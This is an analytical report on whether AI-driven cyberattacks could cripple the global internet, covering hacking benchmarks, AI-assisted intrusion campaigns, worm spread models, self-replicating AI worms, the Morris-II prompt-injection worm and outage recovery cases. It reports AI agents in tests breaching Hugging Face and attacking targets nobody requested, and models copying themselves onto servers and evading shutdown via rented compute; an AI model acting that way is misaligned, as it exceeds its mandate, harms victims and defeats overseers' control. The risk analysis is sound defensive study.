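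Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates on real software and hardware. Astra completed 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of those Irregular calls "elite". GPT-5.6 Sol had completed 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are not very reliable. Its failure on every elite challenge is more informative, because it shows a limit that Zero Energy did not reveal.

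That limit also bears on OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. AISI considers its results consistent with the rating. Zero Energy fits the second criterion quite well, but one simulated company is not evidence about the "many" real critical systems in the first.

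### How hackers already use AI

In November 2025, Anthropic published the first detailed account of a largely automated spying campaign. It reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. It estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude's reports sometimes included supposedly stolen passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

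An attack that Amazon described in February 2026 is more relevant to network failures. Russian-speaking criminals with limited skills used commercial AI tools to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. They looked for firewalls with weak passwords and login pages open to the internet, and did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls themselves. They usually moved on when a target had better protection.

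By late 2026 such methods were common. Britain's NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were combining cheap open models with software originally made for authorised security testing. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it. These tools search more thoroughly and work faster than people. But the NCSC had not seen them exploit any new kind of weakness, and at least for now they are noisy enough for defenders to detect easily.

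AI systems have also got into real networks without a hostile user directing them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer.

### Would it work on a telecom operator?

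None of the three AISI networks resembles a telecom operator, a domain registry or a large cloud company. Part of the result probably still applies, because these organisations have offices full of Windows computers, and an intruder who takes over the right engineer's account may be able to reach the equipment that engineer manages. The attacker then faces specialised routers, separate management networks and staff who watch for faults around the clock, and AISI's tests did not measure how models handle these.

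Human hackers have got into all three kinds of target:

- **Telecom operators:** In December 2023, Russian hackers wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and cut off service to some 24 million customers. Ukraine's security service said that they had been inside since at least May. A Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon spied on at least nine American telecom companies.
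- **Domain registries:** State-backed hackers in a campaign called Sea Turtle broke into several organisations that manage domain names, including Greece's registry, and redirected some of their victims' traffic.
- **Large clouds:** In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at about 25 organisations.

The hackers who broke into Kyivstar caused an outage, while the other groups mostly sought information. An AI system with these groups' skills could probably break into some operators' networks, but it would have to cause about 67 outages the size of Kyivstar's at once to seriously degrade the global internet.

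Cost would not prevent a large state from using AI to attack every network on the internet. At $168 a run, one attempt on each of the nearly 80,000 autonomous systems would cost about $13 million. Attacking a real operator would cost far more than attacking a small simulated company, but a large state could afford even a hundred times the $13 million.

Staying hidden is harder. Suppose an attacker has an independent 90% chance of remaining unnoticed at each of 50 operators until the day of the attack. The chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. One discovery would warn the other 49 operators, though it might not save them. The attacker could shorten the time it needs to stay hidden by breaking into all 50 within days, and AI's speed would help most with this.

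### What defenders have built

Anthropic limited the April release of Mythos Preview to a group that included Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. It promised up to $100 million in free use under the programme, called Project Glasswing.

Besides Patch the Planet, the programme behind Calif's work on PHP, OpenAI offers its own security tools, called Daybreak. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that the company's $1 billion subsidy covers six months of model access, training and support. The subsidy starts in the United States, for organisations such as electricity companies, local governments and small banks.

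DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) cautions that high scores on artificial tests may not lead to real repairs. It also describes weekly sessions in which British officials used AI to search the government's public code. A separate British pilot, Project DROMOS, was supposed to last four weeks, but the government extended it to live systems, where it found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. Britain has also set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents to detect and block attacks.

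Defenders can also use mathematical proof, which can rule out a whole class of flaws instead of finding them one at a time. In October 2026, Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are pieces of code that other programs reuse. Engineers once spent 20 person-years verifying a single operating system core, seL4. A separate program checks each of Claude's proofs, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Each proof covers only the property it states, so a program that provably cannot crash from a memory error may still accept a stolen password.

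Defenders also have trouble using the tools they have. In his September article, Martin quotes the NCSC's Dave Chismon on why AI will probably favour attackers in the short term. An attacker loses little if its agent breaks something, while a hospital may harm patients if its defensive agent disconnects the wrong machine. In its annual review, the NCSC still expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage", because they own the network and can watch it, change it and decide what counts as normal. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports the agency's warning that this advantage depends on investment. The two positions are compatible if organisations need several years to learn to trust automatic defence, which would make the next few years the most dangerous.

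### The race to patch

Lohn describes every disclosure of a software flaw as the start of a race between attackers and the people installing the fix. AI is starting many more of these races. In a single month in autumn 2026, developers patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. *A cyber-storm watch went out last month, and almost nobody reported it* (Ward, 2026) reports that the US government's public database added 5,461 vulnerabilities in the week of 12 October, the highest weekly figure since at least 2020.

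Organisations are taking longer to install security fixes. *The Hacking Curve Just Went Vertical* (Coleman, 2026) cites figures from the telecom company Verizon's 2026 breach report. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43, and 31% of breaches began with an unpatched flaw, compared with 13% that began with stolen passwords. Attackers were getting faster even before AI could have helped them much. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that they took an average of 32 days to exploit a flaw in 2021 and 2022 but only five in 2023. Attackers began trying to exploit the PHP flaw before it was patched.

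A simple model shows how hard that gap is to close. Suppose owners patch a fixed share of the remaining exposed systems each day, and half of all systems are patched after 43 days. On day five, 92% are still exposed, and patching twice as fast would only lower that to 85%. General improvement in patching therefore does little against a quick attacker. It would help more if the companies others depend on most, such as large carriers and cloud providers, patched within hours.

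Some equipment never gets patched, because its maker may have gone out of business or stopped supporting it, or its owner may not know that it needs updating. Old home routers are a familiar example, but companies also keep outdated firewalls and servers because replacing them costs money. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, calls this "doing tech on the cheap". In February 2026, the American cybersecurity agency ordered federal bodies to find and replace network equipment that its makers no longer support, but most private owners are under no such order. Attackers can exploit any flaw that AI finds in unpatched equipment for as long as it stays in use. McKim (2026), in *Just how vulnerable are we to cyberattacks?*, argues that easy targets in old software may be more worrying than the most sophisticated attacks.

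### How much harm has there been?

If attackers are using all this ability widely, it should eventually cause visible harm. Lohn's centre, CSET, has published an article titled "Judge the cyber apocalypse by the data, not the headlines". Lohn said in the interview that experts began to warn of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" after Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. Hackers did cut power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, but squirrels continued to cause far more power cuts, and security experts came to use "cyber Pearl Harbor" mockingly. Lohn doesn't claim to know why the predicted disaster never came. Better defences may have helped, or hacking may be a less effective way to destroy things than shooting at a transformer.

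AI companies have been rehearsing for a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access or even power and water, and *Axios* reported that they expect one within six to 12 months. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) makes the harsher argument that they are repeating a 30-year-old script in which serious people's fear becomes evidence that the danger is real. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* similarly argues from 25 years of economic losses that cyberattacks have cost much less than people feared.

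The most direct recent data support the sceptics. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares polls that the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos ran in June and September 2026. The share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident did not detectably rise, even though much more capable models had appeared. As of early November, the NCSC had also not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws companies were patching.

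Three weeks later, it reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both statements can be true, because hackers who adopt AI may be replacing their old methods without carrying out more attacks overall. But *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) reports that demand for emergency help is also growing. And a poll of individuals is a poor way to detect attacks on companies, such as the October theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

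Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* finds that the United States has no reliable measure of how much harm cyber incidents cause or whether that harm is falling. This weakens both the claim that disaster is near and the claim that nothing has changed. The sceptics' case is also weakened by the timing of the September poll, which came before the PHP flaws became public and before GPT-6.2 Astra existed, so it could not have measured harm from either.

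## Testing the claim that an AI botnet could take over the internet

The best-known forecast of an AI attack on the whole internet comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he worried that in six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the danger would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

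Many headlines made Amodei's claim sound more definite than it was. He wrote about what a swarm might be able to do, without predicting that one would do it. The swarm he had in mind was made up of agents that ignored their developers' intentions as badly as the OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face in July, but had greater abilities. The period he gave, March to September 2027, has not begun.

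Part of his reasoning is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. The rest is based on the Hugging Face breach. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the breach. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and some sacrificed their own results for the group. The breach is good evidence of how agents can behave, but it provides little evidence of how many of the world's machines they could capture, because that also depends on the machines.

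### Doubts from security specialists

Sabin (2026) collected reactions for the news site Axios in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Numa Dhamani of the phone-security company iVerify said a complete takeover would be expensive and nearly impossible because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. Dhamani thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of the security firm Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that Amodei had not shown how anyone would carry it out.

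Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, focused on cost. An ordinary botnet is cheap to run because the hijacked devices do the work, but an AI swarm also needs a model and the computing power to run it. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the provider can spot the activity and cut it off. An attacker who uses an open-weight model avoids that risk but has to pay for the computing.

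Other specialists took the warning more seriously. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, because they would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson of Ivanti, which sells software for managing company devices, argued that thousands of agents could cause real disruption even if their decisions were only good enough.

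The two groups are mostly answering different questions. A literal takeover would mean controlling most of the 20 billion or more devices that industry analysts count online. 凤凰网's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026) reports that in March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that together had infected more than 3 million devices, or about 0.015% of 20 billion. A botnet could do enormous damage with far fewer machines than a takeover would require, so Amodei could be right about the financial damage even if he is wrong about the takeover.

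### How earlier worms spread and stopped

An AI botnet would have to spread like a worm to infect millions of machines, and there are almost 40 years of evidence on how far worms spread.

| Worm | Reach | Harm | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, November 1988 | Perhaps 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet | Machines too slow to use for a day or more | Programmers shared fixes, and some sites disconnected |
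| Slammer, January 2003 | At least 75,000 servers | Congested networks, cancelled flights, failed cash machines | It ran out of vulnerable servers, and networks blocked its traffic |
| Conficker, from November 2008 | Millions of Windows computers | Large clean-up costs | Companies and registries blocked its channel for receiving orders |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Organisations in more than 60 countries | Over $10 billion | It searched for victims mainly inside connected company networks |

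Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, gave his worm several ways to break into computers, including a flaw in a mail program and a list of common passwords. He apparently meant it to spread quietly. But the worm sometimes installed itself on machines that already had a copy, and the copies piled up until the machines could do nothing but run them. The figure of 6,000 infected machines is a rough guess, but if it is about right, no later worm has come close to infecting the same share of the internet.

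Conficker is the best precedent for a "persistent botnet". It used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. Infected machines generated a new list of domain names every day and checked them for instructions, so the controllers needed to register only one. A later version generated 50,000 names a day. Microsoft, ICANN, domain registries and security firms worked together to register or block the names, but they could not clean the machines, and many stayed infected for years. The controllers briefly used the botnet for spam and fake antivirus software. They controlled millions of computers for a long time, and the internet kept working normally.

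NotPetya did much more harm with fewer machines. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. Inside an office, it spread using both stolen passwords and a Windows flaw, so one unpatched computer could endanger many patched ones. It then scrambled the infected computers' disks beyond repair. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that a patch for the Windows flaw had existed for months before the attack.

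The "hundreds of billions" of dollars in damage that Amodei describes would equal the damage from at least 20 NotPetya attacks. That is an extreme outcome, but one successful attack on a more widely used software supplier than M.E.Doc could cause a good part of that damage.

### The mathematics of a very fast worm

Slammer is the best-measured worm. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had patched six months before the outbreak. Moore, Paxson and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak from traffic records in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003). The whole worm fitted into a single packet of data, so an infected server could send copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies.

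The usual model of this kind of spread is the logistic equation:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N)

N is the number of vulnerable machines, and I is the number infected so far. The growth rate, b, is how many new machines each infected machine infects per unit of time at the start, when nearly every vulnerable machine is still uninfected. The term in brackets shrinks as fewer uninfected machines remain.

For Slammer, b can be estimated in two ways. The first uses the scanning rate. During the worm's early growth, the average copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second, out of about 4.3 billion. With 75,000 vulnerable servers, each copy would find 4,000 × 75,000 / 4.3 billion, or about 0.07, new victims a second. The second uses measurements by CAIDA, an internet research centre at the University of California, San Diego, which found that the number of infected servers doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first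 minute. This gives b = ln 2 / 8.5, or about 0.082 a second. The two estimates would match if about 88,000 servers had been vulnerable, and Moore and colleagues thought that 75,000 was an undercount.

Starting from one infected machine, the solution of the equation is

I(t) = N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−bt))

In the model, half the machines are infected when e^(bt) = N − 1, so t = ln(74,999) / b, or about 138 seconds. 90% are infected by 165 seconds.

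Slammer infected more than 90% of the vulnerable servers, but it took up to ten minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a slide presentation on the outbreak, shows that the worm followed the ideal model for about the first 40 seconds. After roughly three minutes, it was sending 55 million copies a second. Its growth slowed because its own copies were competing for the same connections, and some networks had shut down under the load.

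Slammer carried no instructions to destroy anything, so almost all the harm came from this congestion. Many organisations lost their connection because one of their own infected servers had filled the outgoing link. Most large backbone carriers stayed stable, though there were some reports of disruption.

Within an hour, many networks were blocking the port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic) that Slammer used. By then nearly every vulnerable server had the worm, so the blocks relieved the congestion without preventing infections. They were also unusually easy to apply, because little important traffic used that port. Moore and colleagues warn that if the worm had travelled as web traffic or domain name lookups, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm. Attacks on the PHP flaws that AI helped to find in 2026 would present this problem, because they arrive as ordinary web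 requests.

### Worms that work out their own attacks

Every worm in the table carried a fixed set of attacks, so defenders could stop it by fixing the flaws those attacks relied on. Guan and colleagues built a worm that instead uses an AI model to examine each machine, look for weaknesses and try another approach if the first one fails.

The model is open-weight and small enough to run on one graphics chip. When the worm captures a machine with a suitable chip, it installs a copy of the model there. Captured cameras and other small devices send their requests to those machines. The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 Linux, Windows and smart-device hosts. On average, it gained administrator-level control of 23.1 hosts and copied itself to 20.4. It also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training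 ended.

This answers much of Lee's objection about cost, because the worm steals its computing power and no AI company can cut it off. But most routers, cameras and office computers lack a chip that can run such a model, so the number of captured machines that have one would still limit how many attacks the worm could work on at once.

The laboratory network was also easy to attack, because the researchers had given the hosts common real-world weaknesses. They deliberately did not teach the worm to hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the experiment is stronger evidence of adaptation than of stealth. It adds that familiar measures would still interrupt the spread: dividing a network into sections, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and patching.

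*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could break into servers with planted flaws and set up a working AI agent there. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%, compared with 6% for the older Opus 4 and 0% for GPT-5. A small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in 33% of attempts, and each copy could go on to attack another server.

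These results bear on a disagreement reported in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, an Associated Press story carried by Hürriyet Daily News. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, thought a takeover unlikely any time soon because the smartest models need huge data centres, and few places could host a runaway copy. He said he would find the fear more realistic if there were evidence that such a model could replicate itself on other systems. Such evidence already existed for small models, but he still seems to be right about the strongest ones, since Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 installed copies of Qwen in the experiment rather than copies of themselves.

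Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technological risks, described a way around this. An AI system could rent computing from a cloud company, or use someone's account without the owner noticing, and its original developer could not then shut it down. That is possible, but the cloud company could still shut it down, so a swarm of this kind would last only as long as it looked like an ordinary customer.

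### Worms that travel by message

Some AI-related worms spread through messages instead of searching for machines. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi created Morris-II, which *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes as a self-replicating attack on AI email assistants. Its text gets an assistant to follow hidden instructions and copy that text into other messages. It can spread only among people whose assistants read and send email with few checks, but the number of such people grows every year.

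Calif, the firm that found one of the PHP flaws, also targeted WeChat, which is much more widely used. Sabin reports that its researchers, with help from AI models, built a worm that could hijack a WeChat account, read its private messages and spread to the owner's contacts without anyone clicking on anything.

WeChat shows how a worm might get past the diversity that Dhamani relies on. Its roughly 1.4 billion users, most of them in China, run the same app on many kinds of phone. If a worm made WeChat unusable for a day, that alone would come close to the 1.6 billion people in the definition of serious global degradation. But all the messages pass through one company, Tencent, which can shut the worm down by filtering them or pushing out a new version of the app.

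### Reach against speed

In the growth equation, AI raises N, because a worm that can use many flaws has many more potential victims. But AI seems to lower b, because working out an attack takes far longer than sending a packet.

Guan and colleagues' results give a very rough idea of the difference. Growing from one machine to about 20 in seven days means doubling every 1.6 days on average, so b is about 0.43 a day. If 100 million machines were as vulnerable as those in the laboratory, then under the ideal model the worm would control half of them after ln(100 million) / 0.43 days, or about six weeks. The true early rate was probably higher, since the worm was running short of victims by the end. Better models would also speed up the spread, but having to find victims scattered across the internet would slow it down.

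Six weeks is long enough for people to react, which Slammer never allowed. If defenders clean up a share r of the infected machines each day, the equation becomes

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − rI

and the worm dies out if r is larger than b. With b at 0.43, defenders would have to clean each infected machine within 2.3 days on average. For Slammer they would have had 12 seconds.

A company with a competent security team could often remove the worm within 2.3 days if it noticed the intrusion. The owner of a forgotten camera never will, as Conficker's long survival shows. An adaptive worm could therefore remain permanently in neglected equipment but have trouble keeping control of the most important networks. The main uncertainty is how well the worm could hide. If each copy avoided detection, the average time before removal might be months, and a small b would be enough.

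The variety of machines on the internet would still slow the worm, because it needs a working attack for each kind. Most phones and home computers also sit behind a router or a mobile operator's equipment that blocks unsolicited incoming connections. An AI model can look for another way in, but there may not be one.

A more dangerous attack would use AI to find a dozen serious flaws in popular software, then exploit them all with an ordinary worm instead of a swarm. The worm would spread quickly because it wouldn't have to wait for an AI model to run, and it would have far more vulnerable machines to infect than Slammer did. Defenders could capture a copy, identify the 12 flaws and patch them, but probably not before the worm had infected most of the machines it could reach.

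### The price of 100,000 break-ins

The UK AI Security Institute reported a cost of $168 for a successful attack on its hardest test network. That figure allows a crude check on whether cost protects the internet. At that price, attacking 100,000 organisations would cost $16.8 million, which many governments and some criminal groups could pay.

The sum is too low, partly because nobody was defending the test network. Real break-ins would cost more, and many would fail at any price. At 15.4 hours a run, finishing 100,000 runs in a week would also take more than 9,000 agents working around the clock. A provider would probably notice that many agents hacking on its service, although the Hugging Face breach suggests that it might not. An attacker who ran capable open models instead would need a large supply of chips.

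This estimate may also be far too high. The median cost of a success more than halved between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Many small organisations have weaker networks than the simulated company, and an attacker could reuse tools that worked on one target against similar ones. Attacking a supplier lowers the cost per victim further. The NotPetya hackers broke into one small software firm and got access to thousands of its customers.

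So Lee is right that computing power is a constraint, but it limits how fast a swarm can work more than whether anyone could afford one. Even if all 100,000 break-ins succeeded, the attacker would control many office networks but hardly any of the phones, home networks and mobile networks that most people use to get online.

### How much traffic a botnet can send

The most direct way to turn hijacked machines against the internet is a DDoS attack. On 21 October 2016, attackers used a botnet of cameras and routers infected with Mirai to flood Dyn with traffic. Dyn, an American company, ran name servers for Twitter, Netflix, Spotify and many other sites. For several hours, large numbers of people in North America and Europe could not reach those sites, although the sites were undamaged. Mirai infected 65,000 devices on its first day and more than 600,000 at its peak, according to 凤凰网. Dyn estimated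 that up to 100,000 infected devices took part in the attack.

Floods have grown much larger since then. Cloudflare reported an attack of 7.3 terabits (trillion bits) per second in May 2025 and one of 31.4 terabits per second late that year. The larger attack lasted 35 seconds, and Cloudflare's systems blocked it automatically. The main botnet behind these records, Aisuru, was among the four that the authorities acted against in March 2026. If each of the more than 3 million devices in those botnets sent just ten megabits per second, together they would produce about 30 terabits per second, so a flood of that size doesn't require AI.

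| | Terabits per second |
|---|---|
| Largest attack Cloudflare reported for 2025 | 31.4 |
| Cloudflare's own network, end of 2025 | About 450 |
| All international internet links, 2025 | About 1,800 |

The 2025 attack amounted to about 7% of Cloudflare's capacity and less than 2% of TeleGeography's annual estimate of the capacity of the world's international links. An attack ten times as large would still amount to less than 20% of the international capacity. If each device sent ten megabits per second, matching that capacity would take about 180 million devices, or about 60 times as many as the four botnets had.

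These totals make the network look safer than it is, because attacks aren't spread evenly across it. A tiny fraction of 31 terabits per second would overwhelm most companies' connections and those of some small countries. Ordinary traffic also already uses much of the capacity. But when too many infected devices share one provider, their traffic jams that provider's outgoing links before it reaches the target, which weakens the attack. This happened with Slammer and again in 2025, when Aisuru's floods slowed service for other customers of American providers whose networks held many of the infected devices. A giant botnet would probably cause many local jams before it could fill the world's main links.

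A controller who jammed the whole internet would lose contact with most of the botnet, which could then follow only the instructions it already had. Owners of the infected machines would also have a strong reason to unplug them.

### From hijacked machines to lost connections

An attacker can take people offline more reliably by destroying the equipment they connect through. Over three days in October 2023, somebody wiped the software on more than 600,000 home and small-office routers belonging to one American provider's customers. The routers never worked again, and the provider had to replace them.

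Cutting off 1.6 billion people this way would be much harder. If four people share each router, the attacker would have to destroy 400 million routers, nearly 700 times as many as were destroyed in 2023. The routers would come from many makers and run different software, and people with mobile data could still get online with their phones. AI could find flaws in more router models than any human team has time to examine, but it would still need a way to reach the routers, many of which accept outside instructions only from the provider's management system.

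That management system is a much better target than the routers behind it. One break-in there could disable every router a provider has supplied, just as control of CrowdStrike's update system would give an attacker access to millions of computers without infecting each one. A hundred million hijacked cameras would be a serious nuisance, but attackers who controlled a few hundred well-chosen computers at carriers, equipment makers and software suppliers could cut off far more people. AI agents that break into one company at a time are better suited to capturing those computers than to taking over the entire internet.

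## Estimating how long an outage would last

An attacker who captured a few hundred well-chosen computers might cut off a huge number of people, but would also have to keep them cut off. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline. *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026) cites a Reuters figure of about 3.5 billion users, more than twice the 1.6 billion people in the definition of serious global degradation. The outage fell short of that level mainly because it didn't last a full day. Reuters put it at nearly six hours, and the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes put it at more than seven.

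An outage would have to last more than a week in most countries at once to count as a global collapse. Most faults fall far short of that, so the most important causes are those that stop engineers from making repairs.

### The order of repair

Engineers have to make repairs in order, because most steps depend on an earlier one. They first regain access to the broken equipment, either over a management network (links for controlling it) or by travelling to it. The equipment then needs electricity and software that no intruder has altered. Once the routers are running, they have to exchange routes with their neighbours again, and name servers have to become reachable, before anyone can find a website. Services then have to return gradually, because millions of devices reconnecting at once can crash them again.

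Restoring routes is usually quick, since routers pass on a correct announcement within minutes. But reaching the equipment and diagnosing the fault can take most of a day, even without an attack.

### How Facebook locked itself out

Facebook (2021) traced its outage to routine maintenance on its backbone, the private network that connects its data centres. A command meant to check the backbone's capacity disconnected all the data centres. An auditing program should have blocked the command but had a bug.

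Facebook's name servers were still running, but they withdraw their own BGP routes when they lose contact with the data centres, because that normally means something is wrong with the servers' own connection. This time they all lost contact at once, so they all withdrew their routes. The routes were gone by 15:58 UTC, 18 minutes after Cloudflare first saw unusual changes. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* compares the effect to someone pulling the cables out of every data centre at once.

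Both the normal connection to the equipment and the backup management network were down, and many of the tools for investigating faults needed the missing name servers. "Everyone is just sort of standing around," an employee told NBC News, as quoted by APNIC (2021). Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, where locks and tamper-resistant routers designed to keep intruders out slowed them down. Some employees' badges reportedly stopped opening doors.

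After fixing the backbone, Facebook still had to restore traffic in stages. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook had practised a gradual recovery in "storm" drills that take a whole region offline, but it had never practised losing the entire backbone. It promised to look for ways to simulate that.

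The failure also put a load on other networks, because billions of devices kept trying to look up the addresses of Facebook's services. Bill Woodcock of Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that supports internet infrastructure, told Krebs on Security (2021) that stray name lookups rose 40% worldwide.

Facebook decided that its strict physical security was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. That seems right for accidents, but an attacker who caused the same failure on purpose would benefit from the delay.

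### How Rogers lost its own management network

Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecom operators, had a longer outage on 8 July 2022. More than 12 million customers, including the operator of a national payment system, lost mobile and fixed-line service. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the Canadian regulator, reconstructs what happened.

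During the sixth of seven stages of a network upgrade, Rogers staff tidying up router settings deleted a filter that had kept most internet routes out of the company's core routers. The routers then received the full set of routes, ran out of memory and crashed. A limit on how many routes they would accept would have prevented this, but Rogers had not set one. The company had first rated the upgrade as high risk, but its risk formula lowered the rating each time a stage went well. By the sixth stage the rating was "low", so nobody had to test the change in a laboratory.

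| Time after the change | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Core routers can no longer carry traffic |
| 1 hour 17 minutes | Technology chief warns rivals Bell and Telus of the outage and a possible cyberattack |
| 2 hours 7 minutes | Staff reach the network operations centre |
| 3 hours 56 minutes | Rogers notifies the companies that run the 911 emergency networks |
| About 5 hours | Rogers sends other operators' SIM cards to its remote sites |
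| About 14 hours | Engineers identify the cause |
| 15 hours 49 minutes | Some subscribers have service again |
| 26 hours 17 minutes | Outage ends |

Engineers spent more than half of that time finding the cause. The management network ran over the failed core, so they could not read the routers' error logs remotely. They also had trouble reaching each other, because most of them used Rogers phones and Rogers internet at home. The company had made several changes that night, and its engineers first focused on undoing the wrong one.

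A "failing on" fault disrupted emergency calls. Rogers's radio masts kept working while its core network was down, so many phones stayed connected to Rogers instead of switching to another operator to reach 911.

Rogers had learned from an outage in 2021 to limit how many phones could register at once, and this time its network did not collapse again as customers reconnected.

Rogers has since limited the routes its core accepts, built a physically separate management network, bought backup connections from other companies and given its crisis staff phones that work on other networks. It was still separating its mobile core from its fixed-line core when Xona Partners wrote. In *Telecom* (2024), a letter to Rogers, the regulator, the CRTC, accepted that these measures addressed the cause. In September 2022, 12 Canadian operators agreed to lend each other staff and equipment in a major outage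 and to carry each other's emergency calls. But Xona Partners doubted that competitors could have taken on Rogers's more than ten million mobile customers.

### Damage that outlasts the attack

Facebook and Rogers could restore their old settings once they reached the equipment. An attacker can prevent this by erasing the software a device needs to start.

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers did this to customers of KA-SAT, a European satellite broadband service. *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), by Viasat, the American company that owns the network, reports that the attackers got in through a badly configured remote-access device and reached the management network. From there they sent ordinary management commands to many modems at once, overwriting data in the modems' memory. Tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere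 in Europe dropped off the network, most of them within about 45 minutes. Britain, the EU and the United States blamed Russia, as BTW Media notes.

A factory reset could restore the modems. Viasat repaired some by satellite, but modems that couldn't join the network couldn't download anything, so the company decided that posting new ones was the most efficient solution for many customers. It had stabilised the network within several days, but almost five weeks after the attack it had shipped nearly 30,000 modems and was still sending more.

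In October 2023, an attack wiped one American provider's routers and permanently damaged them. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that independent experts considered it one of the most serious attacks ever on the country's telecom sector. *Threat actors destroyed hundreds of thousands of routers from one service provider* (Mobile Europe) reports that 49% of the provider's modems disappeared from public scans. *Hundreds of thousands of routers of a US provider destroyed* (heise online) describes scans that found about 360,000 more devices from other makers on the same network three days later. If those were replacements, the provider averaged about 120,000 installations a day.

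Even that rate would be too slow after a global attack. If 100 providers each replaced 120,000 routers a day, they would need 33 days to replace the roughly 400 million that 1.6 billion people share, and factories would probably run out of routers long before then.

Wiped servers are also slow to replace. After the 2023 attack, Kyivstar took about eight days to restore all its services, though some calls worked again much sooner. The CrowdStrike failure took about as long to clear up. These cases suggest that an outage caused by a destructive attack on a single large operator could last about a week, compared with roughly a day for a bad accident.

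### What could turn days into weeks

Kyivstar did not have to compete with hundreds of other operators for help. Suppose an attack wipes core equipment at 100 operators, and each needs a specialist team for five days. With 100 teams, all the operators are back online in five days. With 20 teams, 60 operators are still offline after ten days, and the last returns on day 25. These numbers are invented, but a shortage of people or spare parts could turn a week-long outage into a collapse in the same way, even if no single repair became harder.

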